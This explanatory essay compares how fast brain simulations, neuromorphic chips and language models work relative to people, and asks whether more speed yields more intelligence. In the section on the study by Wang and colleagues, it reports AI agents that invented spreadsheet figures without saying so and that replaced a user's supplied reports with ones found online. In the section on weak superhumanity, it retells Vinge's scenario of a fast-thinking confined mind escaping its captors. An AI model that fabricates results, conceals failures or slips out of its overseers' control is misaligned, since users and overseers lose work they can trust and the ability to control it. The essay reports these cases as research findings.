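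By this standard, nobody has come close to emulating a human brain or even a mouse's. But researchers have built very large networks of simulated neurons, which show how fast computers can run the parts.

*Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, with 47.8 trillion synapses. Each model neuron has no shape or branches, only a single voltage that rises with incoming signals, leaks away, and triggers a spike at a threshold. The team used brain scans to set the number of neurons in each region and the connections between regions, but gave each neuron in the cortex only about 1,000 inputs and each one in the cerebellum about 100. One second of brain activity took 65 seconds to compute when the neurons fired 7 times a second on average, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times a second. A straight line through these two results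 implies that a second with no spikes would still take about 49 seconds to compute, so spikes don't account for most of the computing time at the lower rate.

Parts of the brain with simpler wiring are easier to simulate. Lu and colleagues cite a billion-neuron model of a cat's cerebellum that took 0.78 seconds to simulate each second of activity. The cerebellum has a repeating structure, so designers can keep most of the communication local.

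Simulating neurons in greater detail takes more computing time. In November 2025, a team from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle presented a simulation of a mouse's cortex, run on the supercomputer Fugaku. It has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected brain regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo (UEC, 2025). The Allen Institute's Anton Arkhipov told GeekWire that each simulated neuron is a tree of hundreds of interacting compartments, and that the simulation takes up to 32 seconds for each second of activity. He called this impressive because simulations with so much detail often run thousands of times slower than real time. If computing time grew in proportion to the number of neurons, a human brain simulated in the same detail on the same machine would run about 275,000 times slower than a real one, even if it fitted into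 the memory.

Arkhipov also warned that building such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate". The simulated cortex can't change its connections, lacks the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole regions, and receives only crude sensory input.

All these simulations ran on processors that are millions of times faster than neurons by the usual comparison of component speeds. The simulations are slow largely because many simulated neurons share each processor's circuits. The Digital Twin Brain ran on 14,012 GPUs, so each one handled about six million neurons. Even at one nanosecond per neuron, updating six million one after another would take 6 milliseconds, and a simulation must repeat this many times for each second of brain activity. GPUs update many neurons at once, but they must also fetch data and exchange spikes with other GPUs. Lu and colleagues found that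 memory access and communication limited speed more than arithmetic did.

In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) addressed the communication problem on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Their model has 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about twice as many as the Digital Twin Brain. Messages between processors average only 357 bytes, but the network works best with messages of several thousand bytes, so sending them separately would use about 4% of its capacity. The program combines messages going the same way. It also takes advantage of the brain's slowness. A spike in the model takes an average of 76 time steps to reach its target, so the computer can send the message early and do other work while the message travels.

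Feng and colleagues report about 2,900 seconds of computing but give no ratio to biological time, so their result can't be ranked against the others for speed. Their tests do show how much extra hardware can speed up a simulation. The whole-brain simulation ran about 3.8 times faster on four times as many computing nodes. With half a brain, doubling the nodes from 9,216 to 18,432 made the simulation only about 1.5 times faster. Adding processors leaves each one with fewer neurons to handle but doesn't make messages travel any faster, so the computer no longer had enough other work to do while messages were on their way.

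Memory is the other constraint. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a single modern GPU could do the arithmetic for a simplified model of a mouse brain, but the model would need 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, and the largest GPUs have 288 gigabytes. At 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron, a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, the memory of about 4,500 to 9,000 such GPUs. Feng and colleagues save memory by recalculating each connection instead of storing it. This works only because the connections never change, so their simulated brain can't learn, like the naive machine brain that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

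### Small networks that run 10,000 times faster

Neuromorphic chips avoid the sharing problem by giving each neuron its own circuit. In the BrainScaleS systems, developed at Heidelberg University, the circuit's voltage rises, leaks and triggers a spike much as a neuron's does, but thousands of times faster because the circuit is so small. No processor has to solve equations step by step, so the number of serial steps a neuron needs is irrelevant.

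Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware*, tested BrainScaleS-1, which typically runs 10,000 times faster than biology. It has 384 chips on a 20-centimetre disc of silicon, with room for about 200,000 neurons and 43 million synapses. A standard model of a small patch of cortex, with 80,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, was too large, so they reduced it to 7,712 neurons and 2.4 million synapses and strengthened the remaining connections to compensate. The network ran through more than a year of biological time in 53 minutes, and its neurons were still firing at rates comparable to those in a conventional simulation.

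BrainScaleS-1 reached the same factor of 10,000 that Yudkowsky and Soares calculated, using a manufacturing process from 1999. This result is good evidence that electronic copies of neurons can run 10,000 times faster than real ones when every neuron has its own hardware. It is much weaker evidence about thought, because the network had no task and its synapses didn't learn during the test.

Getting data in and out also took up much of the time that the fast circuits saved. The first set-up took about a minute. After that, changing the network's settings and running it for 10 seconds of biological time took about 10 seconds, although the neurons needed only a thousandth of a second. For short experiments, BrainScaleS-1 was therefore no faster than a brain. When the neurons were very active, the team could record only 30 of them, because the connections off the chips could not carry more spikes.

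Later systems have made different compromises. *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022) reports that BrainScaleS-2 runs 1,000 times faster than biology. However, a single chip has only 512 neurons. IBM's TrueNorth and Intel's Loihi hold far more, but *Verification and Design Methods for the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic Hardware System* (2020) reports that they run at the speed of a real brain. Schmidt and colleagues also cite neuroAIx, a digital system that runs the full patch of cortex 20 times faster than real time. They explain that small digital simulations are limited by instructions that must wait for the results of earlier ones, and large simulations by the exchange of spikes.

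| System | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Speed relative to biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainScaleS-1, reduced patch of cortex | 7,712 | 2.4 million | Analogue circuit | 10,000 times faster |
| BrainScaleS-2, one chip | 512 | 131,072 | Analogue circuit | 1,000 times faster |
| neuroAIx, full patch of cortex | 80,000 | 300 million | Single voltage | 20 times faster |
| TrueNorth, one chip | 1 million | 256 million | Digital circuit | Same speed |
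| Loihi, one chip | 130,000 | 130 million | Digital circuit | Same speed |
| Fugaku, mouse cortex | almost 10 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments | Up to 32 times slower |
| K computer, cortex model | 6 billion | 24.5 trillion | Single voltage | 322 times slower |
| Digital Twin Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Single voltage | 65 to 119 times slower |

No system in the table is both as large as a human brain and faster than one. By a rough calculation, such a system would need about 2.3 million BrainScaleS-1 discs to hold 100 trillion synapses. At up to 2 kilowatts each, the discs would use as much as 4.7 gigawatts, the output of several large power stations. The machine would do 10,000 seconds of brain activity each second, so each second of brain activity would use up to 470,000 joules, compared with 20 in a brain. Newer manufacturing processes would reduce these figures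 considerably.

Distance would also start to matter. Laid side by side, the discs would cover a square about 270 metres across, and a signal in optical fibre would take 1.35 microseconds to cross it. For a network running 10,000 times faster than biology, that is equivalent to a delay of 13.5 milliseconds, similar to the longer delays between regions of a real brain. A machine of this size could therefore run 10,000 times faster without its signals arriving too late. At a million times faster, the same crossing would be equivalent to 1.35 seconds, so engineers would have to stack or shrink the discs.

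The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons. *Syn2Logic* (2026) describes circuits that run a model of its nervous system between 392 and 143,971 times faster than existing simulators. Those figures compare the circuits with software, not with the worm, so they partly reflect how slow the software was.

The worm also shows how far neuroscience is from a full test of fast thought. Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten complete maps of its wiring, and models based on them reproduce some of its behaviour. But researchers have recorded from only about half of its neurons at once, and a wiring map doesn't show how strongly each connection acts. No one knows which details an emulation must include, either. If a neuron's slow chemical signals are essential, a machine could speed them up too, but it would need more circuits for each neuron and perhaps longer chains of steps. BrainScaleS-1 reached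 its 10,000-fold speed with a simplified model of a neuron, and no one yet knows how much of that speed a working copy of a mind would keep.

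## How fast do today's AI systems work compared with people?

The best evidence on how fast machines think comes from language models, because companies already use them to write programs and reports, while no electronic copy of a brain does useful mental work yet. Engineers usually measure a language model's speed in tokens per second. Customers care more about how long the model takes to finish a job, and the two measures can give very different results.

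### One token at a time

A language model reads much faster than it writes. All the words of a request are available from the start, so the chips can process thousands of tokens at once. The model has to write its answer one token at a time, with a separate pass through all its layers for each.

On each of these passes, the chips have to fetch the model's weights from memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), an analysis by a research institute that tracks trends in AI, works out how long this takes for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips. At half a byte per weight the model takes up 500 gigabytes, and the rack's memory can deliver 576,000 gigabytes a second. One pass therefore takes at least

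500 ÷ 576,000 seconds ≈ 0.87 milliseconds

The arithmetic for one customer's token takes less than a thousandth of that time. Companies therefore serve hundreds of customers together, so that they can load each weight once for the whole group. A single token uses only some of Kimi's weights, but a pass for hundreds of customers uses nearly all of them. In Epoch AI's example, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 870 customers, and adding more only slows down everyone's text.

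A pass of 0.87 milliseconds would allow about 1,150 tokens a second for each customer, but real racks are much slower. Epoch AI compared its calculation with 111 tests of a very similar model. The best fit was that memory delivered only 30% of its rated speed, and that each pass also had a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds for things like communication between chips. This gives

0.87 ÷ 0.3 + 5 ≈ 7.9 milliseconds

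or about 127 tokens a second. Moving the weights takes far longer than the arithmetic, but in this case the fixed delay is longer still.

Engineers avoid some of the waiting with speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all the guesses in a single pass. The large model keeps the guesses that match what it would have written and discards the rest. Epoch AI says the best versions produce text about three times as fast, which would bring the rack to nearly 400 tokens a second.

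Long texts slow the model down because on every pass the chips must also fetch stored information about all the earlier tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could together produce 20 billion tokens a second from Kimi K2.6 if each request were 8,000 tokens long. With requests of 128,000 tokens, the total falls to 500 million a second. The higher figure is about 2.5 tokens a second for every person on Earth, close to the speed of human speech. It measures total output across all requests, and Epoch AI assumes that each customer will accept as few as 35 tokens a second.

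An AI system can read much faster than a person because it processes many words in parallel. By the same calculation, the arithmetic for reading an 8,000-token request, or about 6,000 words, takes the rack about one millisecond. A person reading at the average speed for non-fiction would need 25 minutes. Even if other delays stretched the machine's time to half a second, it would read the text 3,000 times faster than the person.

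### Ordinary chips and giant ones

According to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, 10 tokens a second was considered fast enough a few years ago, because people could not read much faster. The largest models now run several times faster than that on ordinary data-centre chips. In February 2026, *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* (Edwards, 2026) put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 68.2 tokens a second. A more expensive fast mode ran at about 2.5 times that speed. *The Sol Also Rises*, a commentary on OpenAI's plans for its GPT-5.6 models, puts the fast mode of the later Opus 4.8 at about 150 tokens a second and the fast mode of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, at about 100.

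Erdil's estimate of 50 tokens a second for 2024 chips is therefore still close to the standard speed of leading models. The companies don't publish the sizes of these models, so it is hard to tell how much of the hardware improvement has gone into running larger models instead of producing text faster.

The American company Cerebras sells a faster alternative to graphics chips. Manufacturers normally make many chips on one disc of silicon, called a wafer, and then cut them apart. Cerebras makes a single chip that takes up nearly the whole wafer and puts the memory on it, next to the arithmetic circuits. This memory is the kind used in processor caches. According to *Cerebras*, an article on the company, it is much faster than the memory beside a graphics chip, but takes up far more space and costs more per gigabyte.

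A Cerebras wafer holds only 44 gigabytes, so a model the size of Kimi K2.6 would need 12 wafers. But according to Cerebras (2026), the wafer in its newest system, the CS-4, can read its memory at 43.2 million gigabytes a second. That is 5,400 times as fast as one of the Nvidia chips in Epoch AI's rack.

In *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol, its best generally available model at the time, could run on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens a second. OpenAI says this is up to 14 times its standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second. At first, only selected customers could use the faster mode. Smaller models run faster. GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, OpenAI's lighter model for programming, had already passed 1,000 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware in February. Cerebras says that its CS-4 produces more than 4,400 tokens a second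 for each user with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model with about 120 billion weights, and that this is up to 30 times faster than graphics chips.

At 4,400 tokens a second, each token takes about 227 microseconds. Reading 120 billion weights at a single wafer's speed would take about 6 microseconds, even at two bytes per weight, so reading memory can't account for much of the delay. The rest must come from other steps, such as working through the layers in order and combining results from different parts of the system. *Serving Intelligence*, a set of slides on the limits of AI hardware, reaches a similar conclusion. It says established technologies can easily reach 5,000 tokens a second for each user, but that 50,000 to 100,000 would take new algorithms and faster coordination within and between chips.

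Speed also depends heavily on the size of the model, so a figure in tokens per second means little without the model's name. When Cerebras opened its service in August 2024, *Cerebras Inference* (Willison, 2024) reported 1,800 tokens a second for the version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and 450 for the version with 70 billion.

### A model built into a chip

The highest published speed comes from Taalas, a company in Toronto that builds a language model's weights into the circuits of a chip. Its HC1, announced in February 2026, runs only Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Taalas claims about 17,000 tokens a second for each user. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* found that the company's public chatbot reached almost 16,000.

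| Hardware running Llama 3.1 8B | Tokens a second |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | about 230 |
| Groq | 609 |
| SambaNova | 916 |
| Cerebras | 1,936 |
| Taalas HC1 | about 17,000 |

The H200 figure comes from Nvidia, and the HC1 figure comes from Taalas. The Cerebras figure comes from independent tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. In *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, Willison (2026) chose not to post a video of the chatbot because it answered so quickly that the video would have looked like a screenshot.

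The HC1 is the closest anyone has come to building the machine that Erdil's critic imagined, with separate circuits for every weight. It has 53 billion transistors for 8 billion weights, or fewer than seven transistors per weight. To fit the model onto one chip, Taalas stored many of the weights in only 3 bits each, which allows eight different values. The Weekly Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, by a contractor who worked on the project, says this clearly makes the model's answers worse. Fast hardware for a weak model is also limited evidence of how fast a strong one could run. The same article reports that a group of such chips ran DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights, at about 12,000 tokens a second, but only in a simulation.

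Taalas has to make a new chip for each new model, which takes about two months, so the HC1 could soon be out of date. AMD (2026), one of Nvidia's main competitors, agreed in August to buy Taalas and plans to combine its technology with AMD's own graphics chips. *AMD-Aktie* (2026) reports that AMD completed the purchase on 17 November without naming a price or a date for the first products. A Russian report, *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026), values the deal at up to $2.9 billion, nearly half of which depends on conditions that Taalas has yet to meet. Taalas had planned to follow the HC1 in the winter of 2026 with a second generation of chips, the HC2, with 4-bit weights and room for a leading model.

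In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, Gwern considers a programming task that took a language model 1.5 seconds on Cerebras hardware. Gwern wouldn't be surprised if engineers could cut this to about 10 milliseconds by hardwiring the weights, merging layers, running the circuits faster with better cooling, and training the model to use fewer tokens. The estimate assumes that all these gains would combine, which nobody has tested. But many of the changes would shorten the chain of serial steps, as a faster mind would require.

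### From tokens to a thinking speed-up

People speak at about 3 tokens a second. Silent thought may be faster, but nobody has measured it in tokens. The last column below compares the AI systems' speeds with human thought at an assumed rate of 15 tokens a second, which is about as fast as people can skim a text.

| Model and service | Reported in | Tokens a second | Multiple of speech | Multiple of assumed thought |
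|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | August 2026 | about 54 | 18 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | February 2026 | 68 | 23 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fast mode | July 2026 | about 150 | 50 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast on Cerebras | August 2026 | up to 750 | 250 | 50 |
| GPT-OSS-120B on Cerebras CS-4 | August 2026 | 4,400 | 1,500 | 290 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on Taalas HC1 | February 2026 | 17,000 | 5,700 | 1,100 |

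None of the multiples in the table comes near a million, and the weakest models have the highest ones. Every multiple changes by a factor of five depending on whether the machine is compared with human speech or with the assumed speed of human thought. The multiples would measure how much faster a machine thinks only if a person and a machine needed the same number of tokens to do the same work, and there is no reason to expect that.

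Many language models now produce long passages of reasoning before they answer, and the user never sees most of this reasoning. Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens of hidden reasoning and then a 400-token answer. At 54 tokens a second this takes 193 seconds, so the user gets about 2 tokens of answer per second, which is slower than speech. At 750 tokens a second it takes 14 seconds, and the user gets about 29 tokens of answer per second, roughly ten times the speed of speech instead of the 250 times in the table.

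It would be unfair to count the machine's thinking time and ignore the person's. The editor in the earlier example spent an hour on a summary of the same length. If the model's answer is just as good, then the model is 19 times faster than she is at its standard speed and 260 times faster in Ultrafast mode. A more complete formula is

speed-up = (machine tokens a second ÷ human tokens a second) × (human tokens needed ÷ machine tokens needed)

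If the editor thinks at 15 tokens a second, she processes 54,000 tokens in her hour, about 5.2 times as many as the model. Multiplying this by the model's 3.6-fold advantage in token speed gives 19, the ratio of her time to the model's.

The number of tokens, the second part of the formula, can also favour the person. *Why we need more compute for inference* points out that agents, language models that plan and carry out a series of steps with software tools, can easily generate hundreds of thousands of tokens before they show the user anything. If a model needed 500,000 tokens to do the editor's job, it would take more than two and a half hours at 54 tokens a second, and the editor would finish first.

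Companies can also use extra speed to improve the work while customers wait about as long as before. Cerebras's technology chief, Sean Lie, says in the CS-4 announcement that being 30 times faster lets an agent do more than ten times as much reasoning or checking in the same time.

### Finished work

Timing a person and a machine on the same job avoids guessing how many tokens a thought contains. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers. The professionals had an average of 14 years' experience and based the tasks on work they had done. The tasks took an expert seven hours on average, and some took several weeks. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared AI models' work with a professional's without being told which was which.

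The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. Models often lost because they did not follow all of the instructions. The experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so the judgements are partly a matter of taste. OpenAI, whose researchers built the test, said when publishing it that leading models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. At that speed a seven-hour task would take about four minutes, but the figure counts only the time the model is running.

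A model that produces a poor report in four minutes has not finished the job. Suppose an expert spends an hour checking each report, accepts 47.6% of them and does the rest of the tasks herself. Her average time per task is

1 + 0.524 × 7 ≈ 4.7 hours

She works about 1.5 times faster with the model than without it, even though the model is about 100 times faster than she is. The model would be more useful if it produced acceptable work more often, but producing the same reports in two minutes would hardly help.

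*Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026), an article for Cerebras, reports that in later tests on the same benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol finished GDPval tasks 5.6 times faster in Ultrafast mode than in standard mode, with no loss of quality. OpenAI claims that Ultrafast mode generates tokens up to 14 times faster. If the full 14-fold gain applied and everything else took as long as before, generating tokens must have taken 88% of the original time. The other 12%, for things like opening files and running programs, would then take up about two thirds of the shortened time. Because that work would remain, even instant token generation would make the tasks less than nine times faster.

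Er also compares two models' speeds on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. Sol in Ultrafast mode took 11 hours and 11 minutes, an average of 16 seconds per question. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes, or 113 seconds per question, with similar accuracy. Sol was seven times as fast overall, although Er puts its token speed at 11 times Fable's. Cerebras ran these tests and profits from the result, and the comparison included no human participants.

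Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, compared AI agents with people on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, such as checking attendance records and designing a company's web page. They hired three qualified freelancers for each task and recorded their computer activity. Four agent set-ups then tried the same tasks, and a program checked the results at several stages.

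On tasks that both people and AI agents completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, compared with $0.94 and $2.39 for the two agents whose costs Wang and colleagues could estimate.

But the agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5% lower than people's, and the agents sometimes hid their failures. In one task, an agent had to copy figures from pictures of bills into a spreadsheet, which is easy for people. The agent couldn't read the pictures, so it invented plausible numbers and delivered the spreadsheet without saying so. In another, an agent struggled to read the company reports a user had supplied, so it searched the internet for reports and used those instead. These agents date from 2025 and newer ones are more capable, but the results show why speed comparisons should include only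 work of similar quality.

The people and agents also did well at different steps. In one data-analysis task, an agent got stuck looking for the right files. When a person found the files first, the agent finished the analysis correctly, and the work took 68.7% less time than it took a person working alone.

### Do people work faster with AI?

Some of the freelancers in the study by Wang and colleagues used AI tools. Those who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than people who used none, but those who let it do the whole task were 17.7% slower and spent much of their time checking and correcting its output. The slowdown is weak evidence because only about 12 of the 48 recordings involved AI, and only about three of those involved people who used it for the whole task. Those people may also have been less skilled to begin with.

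In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, ran a trial to measure whether AI makes software developers faster. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in large projects they already knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. Afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

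The trial measured how early-2025 AI tools affected developers who were experts on their own code. It doesn't show how fast AI could do the work alone, and a beginner in an unfamiliar project might have gained much more. The developers' mistake also matters because many claims about how much time AI saves rely on people's own estimates.

In a follow-up that METR described in February 2026, by contrast, developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a range of uncertainty from 38% less to 9% more. METR did not consider the estimate reliable, partly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and left out tasks that they might have had to do without it. If AI would have saved the most time on those tasks, the follow-up underestimated the time saved.

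### Work with the hands

GDPval and the study by Wang and colleagues cover only work that people can do on a computer. Robots can be slower than people at physical work. In 2010, a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, took about 25 minutes to fold a towel, because it had to keep turning the towel to find the corners. By 2022, a two-armed robot could fold a crumpled garment in about two minutes, but a person can fold a T-shirt in about ten seconds.

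Factory robots easily outpace people when they repeat one movement with parts that are always in the same place. Cloth is harder to handle because it takes a different shape each time, so the robot has to look at it, work out where to grip, and correct mistakes as it moves. Faster chips would shorten the planning, but the arm would still need time to move without dropping or tearing the cloth.

### What METR's time horizon measures

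METR also publishes a "time horizon" for AI models, which many people mistake for a measure of their speed. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and then records which of the same tasks a model completes. Models usually succeed more often at tasks that take people less time, so METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

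A model's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people. A model with a time horizon of four hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person four hours. The model might finish in five minutes or take all day. The figure also does not mean that the model can work unsupervised for four hours.

Suppose two companies offer the same model, but one uses hardware that produces tokens ten times faster. If both versions have enough time to finish, they will succeed at the same tasks and have the same time horizon. A new model may also have twice the time horizon of its predecessor but take longer on every task, because it produces more hidden reasoning. A longer horizon shows that a model can do harder or longer work, but finding out how fast it works requires timing it separately.

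## Would a faster mind be a more intelligent one?

Running a language model on faster hardware produces the same answers sooner. Critics of the argument from speed think a faster mind would likewise have its usual thoughts more quickly, without ever reaching better ones. This objection to the strong reading of step 3 would apply even if machines thought a million times faster than people.

### The fast-thinking dog

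Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, doubted that even a thousand years of "doggy living" would give a very fast dog any human insight. A dog can't play chess because it can't grasp that there are rules or that the pieces stand for anything. Extra time would only give it more thoughts of the kinds that dogs already have.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh turned the remark into the "fast thinking dog" argument. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he says that a faster dog is still unlikely to play chess. He quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote in 2008 that "sheer processing power is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". Walsh says human intelligence also depends on many years of experience and training, and he doubts that a higher clock rate could replace them.

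If some ideas are as far beyond people as chess is beyond dogs, the objection applies to a fast human mind too. But a person, unlike a dog, can work through any computer program by hand, so with enough time and paper a person could in principle reach any result that a computer can. This helps very little in practice, because a 2024 language model needed at least 10¹¹ operations for each token. At one operation a second, a person would need about 3,200 years to produce a single token, and a person who worked a million times faster would still need 28 hours. Either person could do the calculation without understanding the text it produced.

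Walsh's point about experience is weaker where a machine can practise by itself than where the experience has to come from the outside world. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, describes a chess program that began with random settings and learned only from games against itself. It played 3.25 million games in two and a half days on computers rented for $43.20. A person playing ten games a day would need about 890 years to play as many. The program still needed experience, as Walsh would expect, but fast hardware let it gain that experience quickly. Chess suits this method unusually well because a computer can apply the rules exactly and determine who has won.

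### A human mind with more time

Vinge called a mind that merely thinks faster "weak superhumanity". He used "strong superhumanity" for something more than a human-level mind at a higher clock speed, though he found it hard to say what. He illustrated the difference with a dog's mind run at high speed, and allowed that it might achieve something new if someone cleverly rewired it first.

He thinks weak superhumanity could be dangerous, and he uses it to argue that nobody could safely keep a superintelligent machine locked away. He asks readers to imagine being confined to a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years, he says, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that led to an escape. Five years of the prisoner's thinking would take less than three minutes of the captors' time.

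A much smaller speed-up could still let a mind achieve more than any person. At a thousand times human speed, a mind would get through the thinking of a 40-year career in about 15 days. Andrew Wiles spent roughly eight years proving Fermat's Last Theorem, including the time it took to repair a gap in the proof. A mind as good as his and a thousand times faster would need about three days. No human mathematician could keep up with it, even if it only had ideas that a human could have. The example favours speed, because a proof of this kind takes a great deal of thinking and hardly any equipment.

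Speed superintelligence is one of three forms Bostrom describes. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book, a collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and does best at tasks they can divide. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, just as people can do things that other animals can't.

Each form is good at different tasks, which Bostrom calls its direct reach. He argues that all three have the same indirect reach because each could eventually produce the others. For example, a fast human-level mind could spend thousands of subjective years working out how to build a mind of higher quality. This would answer the dog objection if human-level thought can, given enough time, design something better than itself. A fast dog could not start on the problem. People have already built programs that play chess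 far better than they do, so a designer can be worse than the design at a particular task. Designing a mind that is better at everything is a much larger job, and nobody knows how many years of human-level thinking it would take.

### What more time buys in chess

Chess programs make it possible to measure what thinking time is worth, because the same program can play with more time or less. Chess players compare strength on the Elo scale. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

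1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%.

Braun tested the finished program with different amounts of searching. In each search, the program follows one line of play to a position it hasn't yet examined, and its neural network estimates who is likely to win from there.

| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain |
|---|---|---|
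| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The ratings come from matches against limited versions of Stockfish, a leading chess program, so they aren't directly comparable with human ratings. But the gains are large. The program learned nothing between one row and the next, yet it improved by almost 1,600 points just by searching for longer. More time can clearly improve play in chess, but further gains take more and more searching. The first 798 points took only 100 extra searches per move, while the last 137 took 90,000.

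The shape of the game explains much of this. If a player has b possible moves at each turn, looking d turns ahead means examining about b^d positions, so

d = log(positions) ÷ log(b)

In a game with 30 possible moves each turn, a program that checks every move could look only about four turns further ahead, two for each player, on a computer a million times faster. Good programs look much further ahead by ignoring most moves, but each extra turn still multiplies the work. The work grows in the same way in many other problems, including planning a route through many cities and finding a proof by trying out combinations of steps.

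Braun also trained a smaller network, with less than a thirteenth as many adjustable numbers, to imitate the full one. With 100,000 searches per move it reached 2,873, slightly below the full network's rating with 1,000, though the difference is within the margin of error. A hundred times as many searches roughly made up for the weaker judgement. To match the full network's 3,251, the small one would need about 140 times its 100,000 searches, even if each further tenfold increase added as much as the last. This is the closest chess comes to testing the fast dog, and it shows that extra time helps the weaker player, though the stronger one can use extra time too.

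Doubling the thinking time also helps less as the time grows in a version of chess in which players can't see all of their opponent's pieces. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) reports 10,000-game matches between copies of Obscuro, a program for this game, that had different amounts of time. With an eighth of a second per move, Obscuro scored 56.4% against a copy with a sixteenth. With four seconds, it scored only 52.3% against a copy with two. The gain from doubling the time fell from about 45 Elo points to 16.

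In the 1997 match between Deep Blue and Kasparov, greater computing speed made for better chess. In the discussion of *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil put the ratings of chess programs on ordinary computers at 2,400 to 2,500, while Kasparov's was around 2,800. IBM made up the difference with special chips that let Deep Blue examine some 200 million positions a second. If each doubling of thinking time added 50 points to an ordinary program's rating, closing a gap of 350 points would take seven doublings, or 128 times as long. A move that took Kasparov three minutes would have taken the program more than six hours. By this estimate, an ordinary computer could have played as well as the world champion, but far too slowly to finish a game in a day.

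One of Erdil's critics pointed out that people benefit from extra time as well. The critic believed that in correspondence chess, where players have days to consider each move, people had historically gained more from the time than programs did, because they studied a few promising lines deeply while programs spread their effort over too many. Programs therefore had their best chance in fast games. The critic offered no ratings to support this, but it is a reason to be careful about generalising from one program's results, since how much a mind gains from being faster depends on how well it chooses what to think about.

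### Longer reasoning in language models

A language model can think for longer by writing out more reasoning before it answers. Its network has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of serial steps for each token. When it writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result on the next pass and build on it.

*Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) tested DeepSeek's models on tasks based on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. As the tasks became more complex, DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length, stayed almost perfectly accurate, while the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, when it had to answer immediately, quickly fell to chance or zero. The two models were also trained differently, but V3 did better when it could write out its working, so at least part of the difference came from the extra steps.

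The gains run out on harder problems. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested a version of R1 with 32 billion weights on 60 problems from an American mathematics competition for school students. They stopped its reasoning after a set number of tokens, and if it began to finish early, they added the word "Wait" to keep it going.

| Tokens of reasoning | Correct answers |
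|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% |

Doubling the reasoning from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens added 8.7 percentage points, and doubling it again added 7.3. The next doubling added only 1.1. A thousandfold speed-up would allow about ten doublings in the same time, but most of this model's gains came in the first four.

Zhou and Ling's team also found cases in which the model replaced a correct answer with a wrong one as it kept thinking. In one counting problem, it had reached the right answer, 220, by 4,000 tokens. By 8,000 it had changed the answer to 198, on the grounds that it might have counted some cases twice. It is uncertain how often this happens, because the paper's figures don't quite agree. Between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, the paper reports 61 changes from right to wrong and only 43 from wrong to right,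 which should have lowered the score, but the score rose slightly. The small fall in the score after 12,000 tokens is therefore weak evidence that longer thinking does harm.

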